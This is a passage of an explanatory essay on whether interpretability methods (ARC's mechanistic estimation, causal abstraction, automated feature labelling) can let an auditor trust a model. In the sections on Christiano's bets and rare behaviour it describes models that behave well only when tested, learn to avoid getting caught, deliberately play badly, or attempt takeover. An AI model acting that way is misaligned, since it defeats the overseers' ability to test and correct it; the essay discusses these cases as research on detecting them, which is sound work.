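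ARC illustrates this with a circuit of logic gates that takes eight true-or-false inputs. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are true, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The top half combines the eight inputs through seven AND and OR gates, with NOT gates scattered among them. The bottom half combines the same inputs through seven more, and a final gate combines the two results. The output is TRUE for all 256 possible inputs, even though the arrangement of gates looks random.

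With no explanation, each of those outputs is as likely to be FALSE as TRUE, so the surprise is 256 bits. An observer then notices that the final gate is an OR. Specifying this takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits.

Next, the observer compares the NOT gates at corresponding positions in the top and bottom halves. In each of the eight pairs of inputs, exactly one has a NOT gate. In each of the seven later pairs, both have one or neither does. That makes 15 coincidences, at one bit each. They imply that the two halves tend to disagree. This tendency weakens from layer to layer because the observer has not yet found any pattern in the AND and OR gates. At the final gate the correlation is only −0.125, which raises the chance of TRUE from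 75 to 78.125 percent.

Finally, the observer sees that wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. These seven additional coincidences settle the question, because "not both A and B" means the same as "not A, or not B". Swapping the gates and reversing the inputs therefore makes the bottom half the exact opposite of the top half, so one of the two is always true.

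| What the explanation includes | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates in the third row is half of the solution, yet it lowered the total by less than a tenth of a bit. A low total is good evidence for an explanation, but someone using the total to guide their search could easily have abandoned this approach just before finding the rest of the solution.

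ARC also uses the score to decide when to stop searching. It compares the total with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. Picking the best of 1,000 random circuits, for instance, is about ten bits of selection. If the two figures match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. ARC had built this circuit by generating a random top half and adding its exact opposite, so there was no further pattern to find.

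By this standard, even a lookup table can be a good explanation, provided the network has memorised its answers and nothing shorter accounts for them. The score does not depend on whether a person finds the explanation illuminating.

### Estimating without sampling

ARC now mostly uses the term **mechanistic estimate** for a prediction of a network's behaviour deduced from its structure rather than measured on examples. The developer's refusal formula has no such estimate, because the developer only measured its accuracy on test requests.

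ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference with a network that takes n true-or-false inputs. Suppose the best available explanation suggests that the network's average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on each of 100 input combinations tested. Sampling would suggest an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimator must instead give 100/2ⁿ, or about 0.0001 when n is 20, because it has no explanation connecting those 100 cases with the rest. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects a short explanation of that fact to exist, but the estimator can't give 1 as its answer until that explanation is found.

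The pollster is probably right, but has learned only that the output is usually 1 and can't tell which inputs would be exceptions.

ARC's central conjecture, the **matching sampling principle**, is that waiting for explanations need never cost accuracy. For every network there should be an explanation, no more than a constant factor longer than the list of weights, that allows a mechanistic estimator to do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computing. Write M(c, x) for the network's output, where x is the random part of the input and c is a context that selects the question, and G(c) for the estimate. Sampling 1/ε² inputs leaves an average squared error of ε² times the variance of the output, so the principle requires

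average over c of ( G(c) − average over x of M(c, x) )² ≤ ε² · average over c of the variance of M(c, x)

in about the time that 1/ε² runs of the network would take. With ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 runs. The context c is there to prevent cheating. If there were only one question, the "explanation" could simply state the answer.

The argument for the principle is that large discrepancies have causes. Suppose a naive analysis predicts that a logic circuit with 100 inputs has an average output of 0.5, but the actual average is 0.49. That difference is too large to be chance across so many input combinations. Different parts of the circuit may reuse the same inputs, which an explanation can point out. Or only ten of the inputs may matter, and slightly fewer than half of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. In that case, the explanation only has to say that the other 90 inputs are irrelevant,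 and the estimator can run through the 1,024 combinations.

ARC acknowledges that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is not yet a precise mathematical claim. It also says that an explanation may be as large and as incomprehensible as the network, because only the estimator has to use it.

### AlgZoo, from 10 parameters to 432

In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks to use as test cases. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters (here, weights). ARC's researchers have worked longest on a family of models that process a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest.

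The smallest of these has ten parameters and takes two numbers, so the second-largest is the smaller one. It has two units, A and B, which update after each number. ARC built a perfect version by hand. The first number goes into A unchanged and into B with its sign reversed, and any negative result becomes 0. If the first number is 3, then A = 3 and B = 0. When the second number arrives, the new A is B − A plus the number, and the new B is A − B minus the number, with negative results again set to 0. If the second number is 5, then A = 0 − 3 + 5 = 2, and B = 3 − 0 − 5 = −2, which becomes 0. The score for the first position is A − B, and the score for the second is B − A. Here the scores are 2 and −2, so the model picks the first position, which is correct because 3 is smaller than 5. For any pair, the first score is the second number minus the first.

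The trained network does almost the same thing with less tidy weights. Its scores follow six linear formulas, depending on where the inputs lie in the plane. The answer is always right in four of the six regions. The other two contain the line on which the two numbers are equal. In those regions, the network compares a₀ times the first number with a₁ times the second. a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2,048, so the network can go wrong only when the numbers are almost equal. For normally distributed inputs, the proportion of such cases is 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Estimating the error rate this well by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

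ARC then adds up the surprise:

- The signs of the ten weights, and whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1, come to 14 bits.
- Which of the two coefficients is larger in each of the four safe regions comes to 4 bits.
- The near-equality of a₀ and a₁, to 11 bits of precision in each of two regions, comes to 22 bits.

The total is 40 bits, with almost nothing left over. Training plausibly needed about that much selection to make the coefficients so nearly equal, so ARC considers the network fully understood.

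That success came mostly from checking the regions one by one, and the number of regions grows exponentially as a network processes longer sequences. The next network had 32 parameters, three inputs and 98.5 percent accuracy, and ARC's researchers had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the work. They roughly matched the efficiency of sampling and think they more or less understand the network.

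The researchers got stuck on a network with 432 parameters, which has 16 units, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. They could interpret five of its units. One holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that maximum. Each of the other three holds a maximum minus the latest number, where the maximum is taken over either all the numbers so far or all but one particular recent number.

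Such maxima help find the second-largest number. In the sequence 4, 9, 7, leaving out the 4 or the 7 gives a maximum of 9, but leaving out the 9 gives 7, the second-largest number. ARC's researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that reaches 99 percent accuracy, but it needs 22 units, while the trained network uses 16. Most of the trained network's other 11 units have dense connections that the researchers could not disentangle or match to anything in the handmade network. Small approximation errors also grew as the researchers moved on to more complicated units.

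Five readable units and a working reconstruction would be a good result in many interpretability papers. ARC considers the explanation incomplete because nobody can derive the 95.3 percent figure from it. That seems right, because the handmade network shows just one way to do the task, and the previous section's pizza networks show how easily a plausible method can differ from the one a network actually uses.

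### Has anyone met the challenge?

ARC challenged other researchers to estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network as efficiently as sampling does. Because a single estimate could be right by luck, ARC suggested adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error of the estimates over many altered copies of the network.

Outside researchers have since worked out more of the mechanism, largely by running the network and measuring correlations, but they have not yet deduced it from the network's weights. In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), ARC's executive director, Paul Christiano, still described explaining the AlgZoo models as a huge milestone that ARC could not yet reach.

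A commenter on his post claimed to have reached it. According to an AI-written summary of the work, the network makes mistakes only when two numbers next to each other in rank are too close to separate, and an exact calculation from the weights gives an accuracy of 0.953019, identical to the sampled figure. The code is private, so outsiders cannot check this. The match is a reason for doubt, because even after a million runs a sampled accuracy would typically be off by about 0.0002, so a separate calculation should almost never agree with it to six decimal places. More likely, both numbers describe the same sampled inputs. The commenter would then have sorted the observed errors into types, which may be useful but is not what ARC asked for. The summary also gives no results for noisy copies of the 432-parameter network.

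### Better luck with random networks

ARC has had its clearest success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies plain layered networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The goal is to estimate a particular network's average output over such inputs from its weights, without running the network.

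The average output of a single unit is easy to calculate. If the unit's total input follows a standard normal distribution and it sets negative values to zero, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average by sampling would take roughly 340,000 runs to reach a typical error of 0.001.

A network is harder, because the outputs of one layer no longer follow a bell curve when they enter the next. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues describe each layer with **cumulants**. The first cumulants are the averages, and the second are the covariances, which measure how pairs of units vary together. Later cumulants involve three or more units at a time and measure departures from a bell curve. The researchers' algorithm computes each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, up to a chosen order, and uses the final layer's averages as its estimate. Tracking more orders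 improves the estimate but takes more computation.

For a small enough target error ε, the best version needs about n/ε² operations on a network of width n and fixed depth, compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers units with polynomial response curves. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 standard units each, the algorithms outperformed sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

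How far this result applies to real models is debatable. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents it as the base case of something like a proof by induction, since every network starts out random and training changes it step by step. The inductive step, a way to update the estimate as the network learns, is still missing. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would need advice about which ones to track. But an auditor wants an explanation of what a network has learned, and the result so far covers only random networks, which have learned nothing.

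In June 2026 ARC opened a public contest to improve its algorithms. ARC acknowledged in the announcement that its methods break down as depth grows, even on random networks, and that trained networks are hard "even for tiny models". The contest's first networks had eight hidden layers, and AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) then announced networks with 32.

*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry for the deeper networks that scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. The method runs every network on the same fixed set of evenly spread inputs. This is a better way to sample, but it doesn't explain why a particular network behaves as it does. ARC allowed such entries but had predicted that the best methods would avoid sampling altogether.

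### Christiano's two bets

When Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026, he explained why he still thinks the programme is worth pursuing. He estimates a 20 to 30 percent chance that current methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If they do, a model might behave well in every test because it recognises that it is being tested, and training against bad behaviour would mainly teach it to avoid getting caught. He considers ARC's approach the most promising single backup.

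The approach rests on two bets. One is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Someone who simulates billiard balls may be surprised to see them gather on one side of the table. Christiano argues that in essentially every such case, people have eventually found out why, and their analysis then roughly agrees with the experiment. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls a belief of this kind the "no coincidence principle". Machine learning is the clear exception. Nobody can use the weights of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI language model, to predict how often it will solve a certain kind of maths problem. Christiano believes that such models are more complex than billiard balls but not different in kind, and he thinks this bet is very likely to be correct.

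The other bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians discover and explain patterns by hand. Training discovers far more complicated patterns automatically, by adjusting weights a little at a time, and ARC hopes that a similar search, run alongside training, could build up the explanation. If the search took as much compute as the training, the total would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. Christiano gives this bet less than even odds.

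He puts the overall chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 percent. He expects its work over the next few years to lower the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20 to 19.6 percent. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

These odds are modest for someone recruiting staff, which makes the case easier to accept. But the historical argument for the second bet is weaker than it looks, because mathematicians have mostly explained patterns that people were able to notice, and the regularities inside a trained network need not be noticeable.

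### The trouble with scale

Nobody has yet produced a competitive mechanistic estimate for a trained network of more than a few dozen parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a language model. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the ARC team reports that methods with access to a model's internals beat naive sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs from small transformers. The team then moved to theoretical work on simpler models, including random ones, which is not obviously encouraging.

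ARC considers the retreat deliberate. It wants methods that can handle larger models by using more computing power alone, and it would rather get these exactly right on simple networks than approximately right on complicated ones. Christiano says he is prepared to drop any method that scales worse than training. He also doubts that other interpretability approaches could explain any of the AlgZoo models, and adds that because ARC has a fairly precise sense of "explain", its own work is obviously unfinished.

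He has a point about the standard, because the coset account of group multiplication passed every test its discoverers devised, and only a calculated guarantee exposed the gap. But no method can meet that standard even on a 432-parameter network, so it does not help an auditor who has to decide about a language model this year.

### Rare behaviour

An estimate of average accuracy may also be very precise and still miss a rare but serious failure. Suppose a model writes secure code except in response to one request in a billion, when it inserts a vulnerability. An estimate that ignores this case is wrong by one part in a billion. Even the analysis of the ten-parameter network, which ARC considers complete, was much less precise than that.

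ARC replies that one should estimate the probability of the rare event itself. A second program, the catastrophe detector, returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 if not, so the average of its values is the probability of catastrophe. Sampling is nearly useless for events this rare, but knowing their structure can help. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, and sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs to detect one. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which takes about three million runs.

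ARC reports that, on random networks, its algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N with a relative error below 30 percent, using roughly the computing power of N sampled runs. N runs would provide almost no information about events that rare. This is the best evidence so far that the programme could reveal something that testing cannot, although it again applies only to networks that have learned nothing.

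In the comments on his post, Christiano describes how this might work for a chess program that sometimes deliberately plays badly. An estimator of the program's chance of winning a particular game would return a lower number when the program holds back, because the explanation has to include whatever makes it lose. This would work even though the explanation would never contain the words "it isn't trying". Likewise, an estimator could give the probability that investigating some incident would turn up something horribly wrong, and that probability should jump if a model starts trying to take over.

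An auditor who accepted such a figure would be relying on three things besides the estimator.

This approach also depends on asking the right question. One commenter objected that whether a model serves people's intentions depends on the people and the circumstances, so no analysis of the computation alone can settle it. Another asked how ARC would preserve a property's intended meaning when turning a hypothesis into a training objective. Christiano replied to the second that ARC is starting with computational phenomena, which have precise definitions, and plans to move on to observable ones. For properties that nobody can define, he has ideas but not a complete account. He also concedes that his question about investigations fails if a model takes over in a way that no investigation would reveal.

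Someone also has to specify the inputs. Inputs drawn from a bell curve or fed to a logic circuit can be described exactly, but there is no exact description of the requests that people will send to a language model. ARC would have to use a learned model of the world instead, which could have errors of its own.

The estimate still depends on the explanation, which ARC does not require the estimator to be able to verify. Some facts about a network are accidents of training that have no short proof, so the explanation may assert them without one. ARC considers this acceptable because the estimates would have to be accurate on average across training runs. An auditor can test that accuracy for common events by sampling, as Wu, Lecomte and colleagues did. For a one-in-a-billion event, the test would need too many samples to be practical, so the auditor would have to trust that accuracy on common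 events carries over to rare ones.

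## How one network can be matched to many algorithms

Hardly anyone can deduce a trained network's behaviour from its weights, so most explanations of language models are based on interventions. But an algorithm can correctly predict the results of interventions without describing anything the network does. This is the most serious technical objection to accepting an explanation because its predictions are correct.

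### Swapping states between inputs

**Causal abstraction** is a formal method that uses interventions to test whether an algorithm matches a network. A researcher writes an algorithm with explicit intermediate steps and chooses a map from the network's internal states to the values of those steps. The algorithm matches the network if changing the value of a step always has the same effect on the output as the corresponding change in the network.

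Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher thinks that it first computes s = a + b and then adds c. The network has two units. Unit 1 computes a + b + c, unit 2 computes a + b − c, and the output is the value of unit 1. Neither unit holds s, but half the sum of the two units equals s, and half their difference equals c. Those two formulas are the map. It also works in reverse, since s + c and s − c give back the two units. The researcher now runs two inputs and moves s from one run into the other:

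| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | s | c | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input: 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Second input: 4, 5, 7 | 16 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| First input, with s from the second | 12 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 12 |

The algorithm also gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the two agree on this swap.

A rival algorithm might compute t = b + c first and then add a. It gives the same answers on ordinary sums, but moving t from the second input into the first should produce 1 + 12 = 13. No map can make this network do that reliably, because its units store only a + b and c. The inputs 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 put the units in the same state, yet after the swap the rival algorithm gives 13 for one and 14 for the other. Here the test correctly rejects the rival algorithm.

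Researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and report the **interchange intervention accuracy**:

accuracy = (swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output) / (all swaps tested)

If the network and the algorithm agree on 850 of 1,000 swaps, the score is 85 percent. In a large network nobody can guess the map, so distributed alignment search trains one to make the network's outputs after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), from the group that developed the method, holds that an algorithm with a score of 100 percent faithfully explains how the network behaves under the swaps tested.

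### When the map can be anything

The original method only allowed rotations, a restricted kind of linear map in which each value is a weighted sum of activations. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task perfectly matches every network that performs the task. The proof has five assumptions:

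- It must be possible to list the inputs one by one, as with texts.
- Different inputs must lead to different states in every layer, so that the network never loses information about its input. The adding network above fails this condition, which is why it could rule out the rival algorithm.
- Every layer must have states that lead to each possible output.
- The network must have enough units, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps, with at least one to spare in each layer.
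- The network must perform the task correctly.

Large language models seem to come close to meeting the first four conditions. Sutter and colleagues proved that, ignoring rounding, the second almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights.

A small lookup table shows how the map can do the work that researchers credit to the network. Take an untrained network that outputs "Ann" for all four of these sentences, although some of its other internal states would lead to "Bob":

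| Sentence | Correct name |
|---|---|
| 1. Ann and Bob met, and Ann gave a book to | Bob |
| 2. Ann and Bob met, and Bob gave a book to | Ann |
| 3. Bob and Ann met, and Bob gave a book to | Ann |
| 4. Bob and Ann met, and Ann gave a book to | Bob |

The algorithm has one intermediate step, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. It then outputs the other person's name. The map translates each internal state into two numbers. One stays in place during a swap, and the other represents the intermediate step and moves. The map can use the sentence's own number for both, in which case sentence 1 becomes (1, 1) and sentence 3 becomes (3, 3).

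Moving the step from sentence 3 into sentence 1 produces (1, 3), a pair that no sentence produces by itself. The map has to turn this pair back into some internal state, and the researcher is free to choose which. In sentence 3 the giver is the first person mentioned, so after the swap the algorithm outputs the second person in sentence 1, Bob. The researcher therefore picks a state that makes the network output "Bob". The same method works for all twelve such pairs.

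Interchange intervention accuracy is then 100 percent on swaps between different sentences, even though the network gets half the sentences wrong. The network provides only a distinct state for each sentence and the ability to output either name, while the rule about givers is entirely in the researcher's table. The example also shows why the proof needs the fifth assumption. Without a swap, the map returns the original state, so the network's own mistakes remain. The usual score would not include these mistakes because it counts only runs with swaps.

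Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can also be learned in practice. They used a second neural network as the map and applied it to Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from different stages of training. The task was like the one above, with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Only the models with 160 and 410 million weights learned the task. But the algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialised models of every size, including those with 31 and 70 million weights. In the largest model, accuracy on the task began to rise only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100 percent throughout training.

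A smaller experiment shows how the choice of map can change a conclusion. A network with three layers of 16 units took two pairs of items and decided whether the items matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the match to an algorithm that checks each pair separately was much worse in the third layer than in the first two, which suggests the network has finished those checks by then. With flexible maps, the match was almost perfect in every layer, so the difference between layers disappeared. The same algorithm also scored above 80 percent on networks with random weights.

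Flexible maps did not always succeed. For an algorithm that copies the first item and uses it later, accuracy stayed near 50 percent, about what guessing would give. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on 1,000 swaps, it scored over 99 percent on those swaps, but when they used 1.28 million, it could not get above 55 percent even on its training data. The proof shows only that a perfect map exists, and a map of limited size may be unable to represent it.

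### Counting the rivals

A defender could reply that no sensible researcher would use such a map, and that ordinary standards would still pick out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether those standards do so in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One of these networks has two layers of three units and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

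They first looked for sub-networks that still compute XOR when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then tried to read each unit in a sub-network as a logic gate and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per sub-network, or 45,543 in total. Next they took two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of units that matched the intermediate steps. They found 159 matches with a perfect interchange score, including some for each algorithm.

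One unit can have several interpretations. For example, a unit might add two inputs, each 0 or 1, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. All its activations match an OR gate if a researcher counts both 1 and 2 as "true", and an AND gate if only 2 counts as "true".

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As layer size increased from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one perfect match. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

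These totals overstate the conflict somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network can contain two sub-networks that both implement it. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the random noise the researchers added, so there is little evidence for choosing between candidates. The two different algorithms with perfect scores are harder to dismiss, because the interchange test is supposed to show which algorithm a network uses and it could not distinguish between them in this network.

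### An earlier dispute over misleading swaps

Researchers had already debated in 2023 and 2024 whether swaps can create a mechanism instead of finding one. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network with three hidden units that copies its input to its output. The first unit holds the input but has no connection to the output. The second is always 0, but would affect the output if it became active. The third also holds the input, and the output is 2 × (unit 2) + unit 3.

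Suppose the network receives the number 1, and a researcher swaps in part of its state from a run on the number 5:

| Change | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Replace unit 3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| Replace the sum of units 1 and 2, changing both equally | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Both swaps make the network behave as if its input were 5, but in the last row the useful unit is still 1. The sum of the first two units is 1 in one run and 5 in the other, and this difference comes entirely from the disconnected first unit. The swap makes up the difference by changing both units equally, which activates the silent second unit and adds 4 to the output. An equal mixture of the two units therefore appears to carry the input to the output, although neither unit does so when the network runs normally.

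Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, on sentences about who gave something to whom. Distributed alignment search found a direction (a weighted combination of activations) inside a block of the eighth layer. Swapping the state along that direction removed 46.7 percent of the model's preference for the correct name, but swapping the state of the entire block slightly strengthened the preference. When the researchers took out the part of the direction that has no effect on the block's output, the swap removed only 13.5 percent. Swapping along a direction in the main channel that carries information between layers reversed the preference on average, both before and after the same correction.

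In their reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues showed that this correction can also reject a good explanation. The third unit in the three-unit network is obviously the right one to swap, but if we remove the part of its direction that has no effect on the output, the swap from 1 to 5 produces only 1.8. They also pointed out that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 Small changed the model's answer in just 4.2 percent of swaps. They regard a score that low as a failure to find anything. Their own studies regularly report much higher scores, around 85 percent in one case. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that circuits often combine several parts that carry the same signal, so three parts with an effect like this one could together change the answer.

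The reply is right about the correction, and Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the roles of the units in their small network depend partly on how one describes the network. But the comparison in GPT-2 Small between one direction and the whole block is good evidence for Makelov and colleagues' view, since it suggests that the swap used a pathway that plays little part in normal runs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues consider such pathways ordinary facts about how networks represent information, and object to calling them illusions. Someone who only wants to control the output can accept that position, but it doesn't work for an auditor who wants to know what the network does when nobody interferes.

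### Keeping the map simple

The obvious response to the proof about unlimited maps is to restrict them, for example to linear maps. In the 410-million-weight model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. This makes them look more trustworthy than flexible maps, although Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot justify this intuition formally. The linear maps' scores also sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy on the task, which suggests that even these maps may learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps where there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. There is growing evidence that networks sometimes store information nonlinearly, so allowing only linear maps can hide real mechanisms.

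Even linear maps can produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) start with a deliberately absurd rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent model follows this rule, but a model may well have one direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects and another that makes the next verb singular or plural. A linear map can join the two, so that swapping the first pushes the state along the second and changes the verb as the rule requires. The researchers call the result a parasite feature.

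They proved that a suitable linear map always exists if one direction separates the inputs into two groups that are tight enough and another reliably steers the output. They then trained such maps on real models, using a rotation followed by an unrestricted linear change to just two coordinates. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, the absurd rule passed the test.

The more worrying case is a rule that researchers had seriously proposed for two-digit addition. A model might record whether the last digits sum to more than 9 and, if so, add one to the tens, as children learn to do. There is a carry in 27 + 64 but not in 18 + 11. If the model follows this rule, moving "no carry" from the second sum to the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find such a signal in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B using rotations alone. Sutter, Yao and colleagues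 made the swaps work with the slightly freer map.

However, the model hardly needed the two directions the researchers had found, since removing both lowered its accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. That drop was slightly larger than the drop from removing random pairs of directions, and models can sometimes make up for a missing part, so the result does not prove that the directions are unused. Stronger evidence against the carry explanation is that the researchers could use the same carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which carrying never does. This suggests that the map, not the model, had connected the signal to the answer.

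*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds a further restriction by allowing only linear maps that never enlarge differences between states. This could block some false matches, because the proof about parasite features relies on stretching a difference between inputs until it is big enough to change the output. It would not block all of them, since Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved a similar result, under stricter conditions, for rotations, which do not stretch anything.

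### Testing the map on new names

Testing a map on new inputs should reveal whether it has merely stored answers, like a lookup table, provided the inputs are new in the right way. In the main experiments of Sutter and colleagues, the training and test data shared names but no sentences, and the random models passed. When the researchers tested with names that were not in the training data, the flexible map failed on the random model. On the trained model with 410 million weights, it still scored 100 percent, and a linear map also did reasonably well.

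This is probably the best answer to the claim that any network can be matched to any algorithm. It shows that a trained network can contribute something that a flexible map cannot easily supply alone. Researchers who report a high score on "unseen" inputs should therefore say what was new about them.

But a map that works on new names may still misdescribe how the network works. The directions behind a parasite feature respond in the same way to new sentences, so the false match carries over. Both parasite features above passed this check on inputs that the researchers had held back from training. The check also can't be used to choose between two algorithms that both work on new inputs.

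Sutter, Yao and colleagues offer a more direct way to recognise a parasite. They moved the model's state to many points in the plane defined by their two coordinates and recorded how the output changed. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region where the model favours plural verbs. For the absurd rule and the carry, the inputs separated along one line while the output changed along another at right angles to it, so the natural differences between inputs were not the ones that changed the output.

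### Accepting more than one explanation

Méloux and colleagues also consider whether a unique explanation is necessary. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying quantities but predict the same motions. Similarly, if two explanations of a network both predict its behaviour and let people control it, a practical user may not care which is true.

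Whether an auditor can take that view depends on where the explanations differ. Two explanations of the XOR network may match on all four inputs but differ on whether the network would still work if one unit failed. This difference is unimportant for an intact XOR gate, but it matters when someone prunes the network, trains it further or relies on it for unfamiliar inputs. Similarly, it matters whether a damaged network adds by the clock or the pizza method.

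An auditor can accept several explanations for a given use if they all support the same decision. But if one implies that a model will refuse a new kind of dangerous request and another implies that it will not, the fact that both correctly predicted its past responses is not a reason to release the model.

### Does a simple map have to be an intelligible one?

If an unrestricted map makes the test uninformative, some rule about simplicity seems necessary. Such a rule could seem to make intuitive understanding a condition again, since "simple" often means simple to a person. Researchers also have no systematic way of generating candidate algorithms, so they choose which ones to test and favour those they can imagine.

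The lookup table shows that the rule must be narrower, however. The map must be too small to contain the answers, and we can measure its size without understanding it. A linear map between 1,000 activations and 1,000 new values has a million entries, more than anyone could understand. It would still be strong evidence if it gave the right output for far more unfamiliar swaps than a million numbers could store. Researchers who train simple detectors on activations have faced the same problem, and some measure how many bits it takes to describe the detector and its errors. ARC's surprise accounting could likewise add the map's length to the length of the explanation.

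Requiring explanations to be easy to follow would not help either. The carry explanation is as easy to understand as an explanation of addition can be, and its familiarity would have counted in its favour, even though the model probably does not add that way.

Simplicity did not single out one explanation in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, who doubt that anyone should reject an entirely different explanation because it uses one more unit. Researchers also have no agreed limit on how complex a map can be, so they could keep enlarging it until their preferred algorithm fits. As a partial safeguard, they can fix the map's size before they see the scores and run the same procedure on a network with random weights.

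The same concern applies to the developer's refusal formula, which might compute on its own which requests models of this kind usually refuse. A weighted sum of four hundred numbers has little capacity for this, but a formula as large as a small neural network has plenty. The auditor should therefore ask how long the formula is, even if nobody will read it.

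## Features that are given plausible names

The refusal formula would seem far less strange if the developer named each of its four hundred numbers. If the most important ones had labels such as "weapons" and "medical advice", an auditor could read the formula almost like an argument. Such labels are easy to get, but they can be wrong, and even a correct one may reveal little about why the model refuses.

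### How a feature gets its name

Researchers name a feature or a single neuron by looking for something in common among the passages that activate it most strongly. A sparse autoencoder often has tens of thousands of features, so a language model usually reads the passages and proposes the label.

Automated scoring tests the label afterwards. In the original version, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, a language model sees the label and a text and predicts how active the feature will be on each word. The score reflects how well the predictions correlate with the real activations. Suppose the label is "days of the week", but the feature actually responds to a day only when it follows "on":

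| | We | meet | on | Friday | not | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted from the label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Actual activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.63, so the label accounts for 40 percent of the variation. Someone who read only the passages that activate the feature most would probably have missed the problem, because they would all contain a day of the week.

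Predicting a value for every word takes a lot of computation, so many researchers now use simpler tests. In **detection**, the language model only identifies which passages activate the feature. In **fuzzing**, it is given passages with certain words marked and identifies the passages where the marked words activate the feature. All these tests check when a feature is active, but none checks what the network does with it.

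### Names for networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights makes a good null model for this kind of scoring, because it has learned nothing that a label could describe. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which they revised in January 2026, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They did the same with three kinds of untrained network:

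- the Pythia models as they were before any training;
- copies of the trained models in which random numbers with the same average and spread replaced every weight;
- similar copies that kept the trained vectors for reading words in and out, but had random weights everywhere else.

As a control, they also fed the trained models a new random vector each time a word occurred. Nothing in the input then showed that two occurrences of "cat" were the same word.

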